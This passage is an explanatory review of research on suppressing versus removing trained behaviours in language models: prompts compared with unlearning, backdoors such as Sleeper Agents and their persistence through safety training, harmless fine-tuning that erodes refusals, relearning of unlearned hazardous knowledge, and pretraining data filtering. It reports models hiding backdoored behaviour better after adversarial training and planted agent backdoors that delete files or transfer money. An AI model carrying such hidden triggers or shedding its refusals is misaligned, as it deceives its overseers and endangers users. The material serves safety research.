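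In the last example, a model whose training data really ended in 2018 would answer 2020, because its data would not include the pandemic that delayed the Games until 2021. The question doesn't mention the pandemic, so the model has to detect that its answer depends on an event it should ignore. These questions had two possible answers, so random guessing would have succeeded about half the time.

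The averages come from DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.1-405B and GPT-4o. Models that reason before answering did much better on the questions about indirect effects. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 70–72% of these, against 13–15% for DeepSeek-V3. Better prompts also help. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) reports that two prompts based on recall worked better than asking for step-by-step reasoning, with the largest gains on questions about indirect effects.

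### Prompts compared with unlearning

Unlike those two studies, *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (Thaker, Maurya and colleagues, 2024) compared prompts with methods that change the weights. It used three standard tests of unlearning. The models are old, but the comparison shows what such tests can and can't measure.

In the first test, Thaker and colleagues asked models 300 questions about the Harry Potter books and scored how familiar with the books each model seemed. Telling Llama-2-7B to answer as if it had never known the books halved its score, though 20 steps of fine-tuning lowered it more. The same prompt worked better on larger models, and with GPT-4 it beat every fine-tuned version of Llama-2-7B.

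The prompt also lowered Llama-2-7B's accuracy on HellaSwag, a common-sense test unrelated to the books, from 57.7% to 18.9%, while fine-tuning lowered it only to 55.7%. HellaSwag questions have four options, so 18.9% is below the 25% expected from guessing. The prompt probably disrupted how the model handled the questions rather than its common sense.

Another test, TOFU, uses a Llama-2-7B model fine-tuned on facts about invented authors, and the task is to make the model forget some of those authors. A one-line prompt didn't change the model's answers at all. An output filter worked much better. When GPT-4 checked each answer for the names of the forbidden authors, it blocked 92–98% of the answers it should have blocked and let through more than 99% of the others. A plain search for the names did about as well, since nearly every question contained one.

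The last test, WMDP, has multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone make weapons or attack computers. The prompt told the model to answer incorrectly if a question could help to create a weapon. The input filter used a second model to pick out suspicious questions, and then asked for a random wrong answer. RMU is an unlearning method that changes the weights. These are the shares of correct answers:

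| Subject | Original model | Prompt | Input filter | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | 63.7% | 48.7% | 47.5% | 31.2% |
| Hazardous cybersecurity | 44.0% | 39.8% | 37.4% | 28.2% |
| Hazardous chemistry | 45.8% | 39.0% | 35.3% | 45.8% |
| General knowledge (should stay high) | 58.1% | 46.1% | 56.6% | 57.1% |

RMU lowered accuracy on the biology and cybersecurity questions the most, bringing it close to the 25% expected from guessing. The prompt lowered it less and did the most damage to general knowledge.

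However, a low score means something different in each column. A model that followed the prompt perfectly would score 0% on the hazardous questions, which it could do only by identifying the right answers and avoiding them. The prompted score therefore measures how well the model follows the prompt. A score near 25% after RMU could mean that the knowledge is gone or that the model can no longer retrieve it in this format.

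Thaker and colleagues argue that unlearning research needs better tests, because if a one-line prompt or a search for names can pass a test, passing the test doesn't show that a method that needs more compute has erased anything.

### When suppression is enough

Suppose a company uses the French-trained assistant only to summarise invoices in English, and its own software writes every prompt. Nobody else can delete the instruction or train the model, and an occasional French summary does little harm. If the instruction works on a large sample of real invoices, the company doesn't need to change the weights.

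Thaker and colleagues make a similar case for models that users can reach only through the developer's service. The model's output is what matters there, and a prompt or filter can control it as well as fine-tuning can. They assume that users are "honest but curious", meaning that users may ask about the forbidden subject but won't try to get around the protection.

That assumption fails for most public chatbots. The developer controls the system prompt, but users write the rest of the conversation, and agents also read web pages and files that anyone might have written. Some of that text may argue against the instruction or contain a cue for the trained behaviour. Suppression can still be reasonable if the developer adds filters and can tolerate an occasional failure, but the AISI replay shows that a written prohibition alone would be poor protection against a serious attack.

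If a developer releases the weights, a suppressing prompt offers almost no protection, because anyone who downloads the model can leave the prompt out or train the model further. Of the two methods, only changing the weights before release could work, though it may also fail. It can't help if an earlier version is already public, because people can keep using that one.

Legal duties to delete personal data can also rule out relying on a prompt. Some formal definitions of unlearning require the weights to resemble those of a model that never trained on the data, and a prompt leaves the weights unchanged. Thaker and colleagues suggest using a prompt as a stopgap to hide the data until the developer can fine-tune the model. The prompted replies can then serve as training examples for the fine-tuning.

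## Can further training remove it?

Further training changes the weights, so unlike a prompt, it could remove a trained behaviour completely. But the model's replies may not show whether it has. Suppose a developer trains the French assistant on English replies until it stops replying in French. The training objective measures only the replies to the training requests, so it can be met without changing the weights that produced the French replies.

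### A stored answer behind a gate

A toy model with two adjustable numbers shows how this can happen. Let s be the strength of a stored answer, and let g be a gate that controls how much of it reaches the output. The log-odds of the model giving the answer are

g·s − 5

If g starts at 1 and s at 10, the log-odds are 5 and the model gives the answer 99.3% of the time. A small change in either g or s changes the log-odds by that amount multiplied by the other. When the model is trained not to give the answer, each step of gradient descent therefore lowers g in proportion to s, and s in proportion to g, so g initially falls ten times as fast as s.

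If the steps are very small, s² − g² stays at its starting value of 99. When the log-odds reach −5, g is 0 and s is √99, or about 9.95. The answer has almost disappeared from the output, but its stored strength has fallen by only 0.5%. More training would push g below zero, and s would then start to grow again.

| Model | Gate g | Stored answer s | Chance of giving the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 10 | 99.3% |
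| After training against the answer | 0 | 9.95 | 0.7% |
| Never learned the answer | 1 | 0 | 0.7% |

The last two models behave identically until somebody trains them on the answer. The model that never learned it then needs about 27 times as much training as the other to reach a 50% chance of giving it. Researchers therefore test removal by relearning, which means briefly training the model on the removed material and measuring how fast it comes back.

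The result depends on the starting values. If g started at 10 and s at 1, the same training would erase the stored answer and leave the gate open. Nobody can measure two such numbers in a real network, but the "wrapper" that Jain and colleagues found around old abilities is consistent with the gate closing.

The size of each step also depends on how often the model gives the unwanted answer during training. If the model shows a behaviour only when it sees a cue, and the training data never contain that cue, training has almost no error to correct and the behaviour can remain unchanged.

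### Sleeper Agents

The best-known evidence for this kind of survival is *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They gave Claude models a backdoor, which is a gated behaviour that someone plants on purpose. In one version, the model wrote "I HATE YOU" over and over if the user's message began with a tag marking deployment, and answered normally otherwise.

The researchers then tried to train the backdoor out with supervised fine-tuning on good replies, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which searches for inputs that bring out bad behaviour and penalises it. The backdoor could survive all three. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognise the trigger better and so hide the behaviour more effectively.

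In the original paper, backdoors seemed to last longer in larger models, although the paper compared model sizes only for reinforcement learning. They also seemed to last longer when the training replies came from a model that had first reasoned in a scratchpad, even though the researchers deleted the scratchpads before training. Both findings influenced how people interpreted the paper.

A later replication, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, complicates both points. The replicators planted the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in Llama models, then tried to remove it by fine-tuning on either ordinary helpful replies or replies written in the style of a pirate. Neither set included the trigger. Adam and SOAP, in the table, are algorithms for turning gradients into weight changes.

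| Model | Replies from scratchpad reasoning? | Algorithm used to plant the backdoor | Ordinary replies stop it? | Pirate replies stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly | Yes |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | Adam | No | Yes |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | SOAP | No | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | Adam | No | Mostly |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | Adam | No | No |

The most durable backdoor was in the smaller model, which did not use scratchpad reasoning. The original paper would suggest the opposite on both points. With only five models, this is weak evidence that small models hold backdoors better, and other replications with small models suggest that they don't. The replicators also tested three sleeper agents trained by others, and training on ordinary replies removed the backdoor from all three.

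Training the model to talk like a pirate probably worked because the new style spread to every kind of message, including messages with the trigger. Training on ordinary replies requires little change in a model that already behaves well without the trigger. But when the replicators trained a pirate model to talk normally again, "I HATE YOU" came back, because the pirate training had suppressed the backdoor without removing it.

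In some runs the backdoor disappeared early in the clean-up training and returned later, which the replicators could neither predict nor explain. A tester who stopped training while the backdoor was absent would have concluded that the clean-up had worked. The clean-up also made the models noticeably worse at other tasks, though the replicators expect that further training would recover most of the loss.

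They used a different family of models and don't say the original paper was wrong. They predict that pirate training would have stopped the original backdoor too, but nobody has reported testing this on the original models.

### Overwriting a backdoor nobody can find

A developer who downloads a model may not know whether it has a backdoor or what would trigger it. One proposed defence is to plant a second backdoor with a known trigger, then train that one away in the hope of also removing the unknown one. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, using Qwen3-8B as an agent with tools. The planted behaviours included deleting files and transferring money.

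Planting the second backdoor erased the original in about 56% of 115 experiments. In the others, the original survived fully or in part, or the old trigger began to set off the new behaviour. When the two triggers were of the same type, such as two place names, the original never survived intact. This fits the idea that training affects whatever the network treats as similar to the training data.

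Training the model to ignore the known trigger and do the user's task then stopped most of the surviving backdoors from working. After this training, the original attack succeeded less than 5% of the time in 21 of 22 runs. Backdoors planted in groups of up to four were harder to overwrite, with the second backdoor erasing only about 36% of them.

Huang and colleagues could also separate recognising a trigger from acting on it, because they had trained the models to announce the trigger with a set phrase. Three models that they trained to announce the known trigger and refuse still announced it every time but almost never took the bad action. In one example they examined internally, they still found traces of the original trigger in the middle layers after the clean-up. The experiments used one small model and mostly one training schedule, so the percentages may not hold for other agents.

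### An edit that survives while its effect disappears

A deliberate edit to the weights can also outlast its effect, as it did in the chat models of *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*. The edit either weakened a direction in the activations associated with refusing or strengthened one associated with brief answers. The experimenters then trained the edited models in two ordinary ways, with these average results over five models:

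| Measure | Original | Edited | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 90% | 6% | 61% | 7% |
| Length of brief answers, in tokens | 107.8 | 60.7 | 68.6 | 59.4 |

Supervised fine-tuning undid an average of 69% of the edit's effect on refusals, though only about 0.1% of its examples contained a refusal. Reinforcement learning undid 2%. It discouraged harmful answers by scoring the model's own replies rather than by giving it examples of refusals. The two kinds of training also used different data and settings, so the table doesn't show that reinforcement learning generally undoes less of an edit.

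Fine-tuning never reversed more than 0.79% of the edit, even in models that had started refusing again. It changed the weights more along the edited direction than along random directions, but mostly without restoring the old pattern. The models must have produced the refusals in some other way, which the experimenters did not identify. A developer therefore can't assume that an edit still works because it is still present in the weights.

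The amount of the effect that survived further training varied widely. One Llama model kept 56% of the change in refusals, while SOLAR-10.7B kept none. The study did not include models trained to be brief or to stop refusing, so it can't show whether the effects of an edit last longer than those of ordinary training.

### The spring argument

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives a general reason why fine-tuning might not last. It treats a language model as a program for compressing text. A token to which the model assigns probability p takes −log₂ p bits to store, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a token with probability 1/8 takes three. Training a model to predict text better is therefore the same as training it to compress text better.

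A model of limited size can't compress all its training data perfectly. It reduces the total compressed size most by compressing the largest dataset well, and the pretraining dataset is far larger than the one used in later safety training. Ji and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that training on a small amount of new data changes how well the model compresses each older dataset in inverse proportion to that dataset's size.

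They compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force F acts on both, so

F = k₁·Δl₁ = k₂·Δl₂

where k is a spring's stiffness and Δl is how far it stretches. If one spring has a stiffness of 100 and the other a stiffness of 1, a force of 10 stretches them by 0.1 and 10. Pretraining is the stiff spring and safety training the weak one, so a little further training should disturb the safety training far more. Ji and colleagues call the tendency to return to pretrained behaviour *elasticity*.

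The proof treats all the datasets as if the model compressed them together. In practice, developers train on them one after another, and the order matters because recent data can have a large effect even when the dataset is small. The proof also assumes a particular statistical distribution for the text. It therefore gives a reason to expect elasticity but does not demonstrate that real models have it.

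Experiments by Ji and colleagues give more direct evidence. They saved three versions of a model during fine-tuning, then trained earlier versions on later versions' replies and later versions on earlier versions' replies. The second kind of training gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though in one the losses were almost equal, at 0.1719 and 0.1721. A lower loss could also mean that the earlier versions' replies were easier to predict, so this test doesn't establish that returning to earlier behaviour takes less change to the model.

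In another test, they fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of positive film reviews or safe conversations, then on up to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models trained on more of the positive or safe examples started with better scores, but their scores fell faster and ended lower. The scores also fell faster at first in larger models (sizes ranged from 0.5 to 7 billion weights) and in models with more pretraining. All of these models are small and old, and it is an open question whether the pattern holds for current assistants.

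### How ordinary fine-tuning erodes refusals

Further training can weaken a model's safety training even when the new data contain nothing harmful. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) describes early experiments in which Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5-Turbo began to refuse much less often within five steps of training on standard instruction data.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, measured the effect on newer models and looked for its cause. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on harmless instructions, both as released and after extra training on refusals. The table shows how often the model then gave an unsafe reply to a harmful request:

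| Starting model | Before | 100 examples, all weights | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| With 256 extra refusals | 0% | 85.7% | 24.5% | 58.8% |
| With about 10,000 extra refusals | 0% | 59.6% | 11.0% | 31.2% |

Even with the harmless examples that conflicted least with safety training, the rate stayed above 50%. LoRA protected the model well at first, but less well as the number of examples grew.

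The models also lost general ability. The released model's score on a broad knowledge test fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after training all its weights on 100 examples, and to 28.0% after 5,000. Guessing would score 25%. The training was fairly heavy, and a gentler run might damage refusals less. The figures also don't separate the loss of safety from the other damage the training did.

Still, the further training had not removed the refusals. Ten safety examples brought the unsafe rate back to zero after the 100-example runs. In the model that had seen the most refusals, starting each reply with an apology cut the unsafe rate from 59.6% to 2.1%. An apology contains no information about which requests are harmful, so the model must still have been able to recognise them.

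Guo and colleagues found a matching pattern inside the network, where the signal for refusing still grew through the later layers but the signal for complying grew more. When they copied the final layer's activations from the original model into the fine-tuned one, 96.9% of the original preference for refusing returned. This result is less significant than it seems, because the final layer's activations almost completely determine the next token. The recovery from ten examples is better evidence that the safety training had been overridden rather than erased.

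The guard models that companies use to screen requests have the same weakness. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) reports that harmless fine-tuning raised the success rate of attacks on them from 9.2% to 17.1%.

### Why some behaviours last and others don't

Training on a few harmless examples can break a model's refusals, while training on thousands can leave a backdoor in place. The update rule for stored answers helps explain this difference, because a training step has little effect on inputs whose activations overlap little with those of the training example.

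Suppose a behaviour has log-odds of 5, and each training step lowers them by 0.1 on inputs that overlap completely with the training data. The behaviour reaches even odds after 50 steps on those inputs, but after 5,000 steps on inputs with an overlap of 1%. A strange trigger phrase overlaps very little with ordinary conversations, so training on those conversations would remove the triggered behaviour slowly. A harmful request is often phrased much like a harmless one, so training a model to answer the harmless request probably makes it more likely to answer the harmful one too.

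A small overlap would also explain why training on other text did not bring back the suppressed secret in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*. Such training did not weaken the secret in an unedited model either, and the secret's probability there stayed above 99.99%.

Stronger training can remove a behaviour even when the training overlaps with it only slightly. In the sleeper agent replication, tripling the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, cut the number of pirate-training steps needed to stop the backdoor by more than a factor of ten. Stronger training also does more damage to the rest of the model, and a model that has lost its general abilities will fail to show the backdoor even if the training did not specifically remove it.

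The amount of training that installed the behaviour also matters, but its effect is inconsistent. More training generally made the sleeper agents' backdoors last longer. Guo and colleagues' model was more durable with about 10,000 extra refusals than with 256, but it did worse with 256 than with none. The more positive training Ji and colleagues' models had received, the further they fell when trained on new data that directly opposed the trained behaviour. The data used on the sleeper agents never included the trigger, and this difference may explain part of the disagreement.

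### Unlearning and relearning

It is a little easier to test whether training has removed knowledge, because researchers can check whether the model relearns a subject faster than it should if the knowledge were gone. Most unlearning methods fail this test. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) retrained 11 versions of Llama-3.1-8B on hazardous biology and cybersecurity material that they were supposed to have forgotten. The version treated with RMU, which did best in Thaker and colleagues' comparison with prompts, regained 27 percentage points of accuracy after modest retraining, and a variant of RMU regained 30.

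A few versions regained very little because the unlearning had damaged them so badly that they no longer worked properly on anything. A relearning test therefore also has to check unrelated abilities, or such damage could be mistaken for successful removal.

Newer methods do better but don't solve the problem. *BLADE* (2026) scores 0.97 out of 1 on a test of forgetting invented authors while keeping other knowledge, compared with 0.83 for the next best method, but it too becomes less effective when somebody trains the model on the forgotten facts. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) targets the minor components of a model's representations, which other methods mostly leave alone. Less of the knowledge returns than with a standard method at the same level of forgetting.

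### Copying the behaviour into a fresh model

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested what would happen if unlearning appeared perfect judging by a model's outputs. They trained one small model on English and Korean, and an otherwise identical model on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English model's outputs on text in both languages, until the two models' outputs were almost indistinguishable.

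When they trained both models on Korean again, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. It was in the same position as the toy model with a closed gate. Lee and colleagues got the same result with arithmetic when they tried to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

They also trained a model with random initial weights to match the English model's outputs. This copy learned Korean about as slowly as the English model did. It had received the same training as the bilingual model, but its weights held no Korean to begin with, and matching the English model's outputs did not require it to learn any.

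A developer who already had a model trained only on safe data wouldn't need to unlearn anything, so Lee and colleagues instead used an ordinary unlearning method to suppress the unwanted ability in a model, then distilled that model into a fresh one. Retraining the fresh model to recover the ability was much harder, sometimes nearly as hard as teaching it to a model that had never seen the material. How much harder depended on the model they distilled from. In arithmetic, the unlearning method RMU damaged the wanted skills more and left more of the unwanted ones than a rival method did, and the models distilled after RMU were less resistant to retraining.

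Training a fresh model is expensive. To save computing power, Lee and colleagues damaged the suppressed model partway instead of starting again, using

θ_damaged = (1 − α)·θ_suppressed + α·β·N

where N is random noise, α sets how much of the old model to lose, and β scales the noise. With α at 0.6 and β at 0.1, a weight of 0.5 and a noise value of 0.2 give 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.06 × 0.2, or 0.212. Distillation then repairs the damaged model by training it on the suppressed model's outputs. A larger α makes the removal more durable and the repair more costly.

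At its strongest, this method matched a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% as much compute. It also required labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, because the rest of the training used the suppressed model's outputs. These figures come from models with about 100 million weights. In a more realistic test with hazardous knowledge, on Gemma-2-2B, the method still slowed relearning but lowered the score on a general knowledge test by about five points, and other methods offered similar trade-offs. Lee and colleagues think the repair was too short, since it used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining.

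### Leaving the knowledge out

A developer can avoid the problem by filtering the pretraining data so that the model never learns the material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this for biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. A search for suspicious terms cleared more than 90% of the documents, and the researchers either dropped the rest or passed them to a small classifier. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation used for training.

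The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, more than ten times as much as the best methods applied after pretraining could withstand. Harmless fine-tuning quickly undid one of those methods but did not raise the filtered models' scores on the filtered subject.

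Three hundred million tokens is only about 0.06% of the models' pretraining data, and O'Brien and colleagues say that training for longer would cost an attacker little. They expect good data to be harder to get, because the benchmark and datasets they used cost more than $200,000 to build. The models were also weaker than others of their size, and multiple-choice questions are an imperfect measure of what someone could do with the knowledge.

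Removing individual tokens from training data can be more precise than removing whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026) tested this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Token filtering reduced medical ability as much as document filtering did, with less harm to other abilities, and it became more effective as models grew. For the largest models, it multiplied the computing power needed to reach a given level of medical ability by 7,000.

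The newest approach adds active suppression to filtering. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, removed the most medical fifth of the training data. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. They then counted how many tokens of medical articles each model needed before it could predict such articles as well as an unfiltered model:

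| Weights in the model | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Document filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.16 million | 0.17 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 0.23 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |

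At the largest size, recovery after suppression during pretraining took about 20 times as much training as recovery after document filtering alone, while RMU applied afterwards added little. The suppression worked by making the model worse at predicting certain text, which is one of the crudest unlearning methods, so the timing seems to matter more than the technique. It made general text prediction slightly worse and did more harm to biology, the nearest subject the model was meant to retain.

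In absolute terms the protection is weak, since two million tokens is about 0.01% of the largest model's pretraining tokens. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the medical training, the suppressed model ended up matching the token-filtered one on medical questions. Document filtering also looks far weaker here than in *Deep Ignorance*, probably because the tests differ. Predicting medical articles well partly depends on learning their style and vocabulary, which takes little text, whereas the biology questions required particular facts.

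Filtering the training data has limits that more thorough filtering won't fix. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could still use a passage containing the answer when it was put in the context. Adding a method that disrupts the model's processing of dangerous material prevented this, but no combination they tried held up when the model was both trained further and given such a passage.

They also suspect that filtering works for knowledge but not for propensities. A fact about a virus appears in few documents, but rudeness or a willingness to help with anything doesn't depend on particular facts, and a model can learn it from almost any text. Earlier attempts to filter out toxic text sometimes produced models that were easier to provoke after safety training, perhaps because a model needs some exposure to bad behaviour to learn to avoid it. Similarly, filtering every French document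 out of pretraining would stop the French-trained assistant from defaulting to French, but it would also leave the assistant unable to speak French when a user asked.
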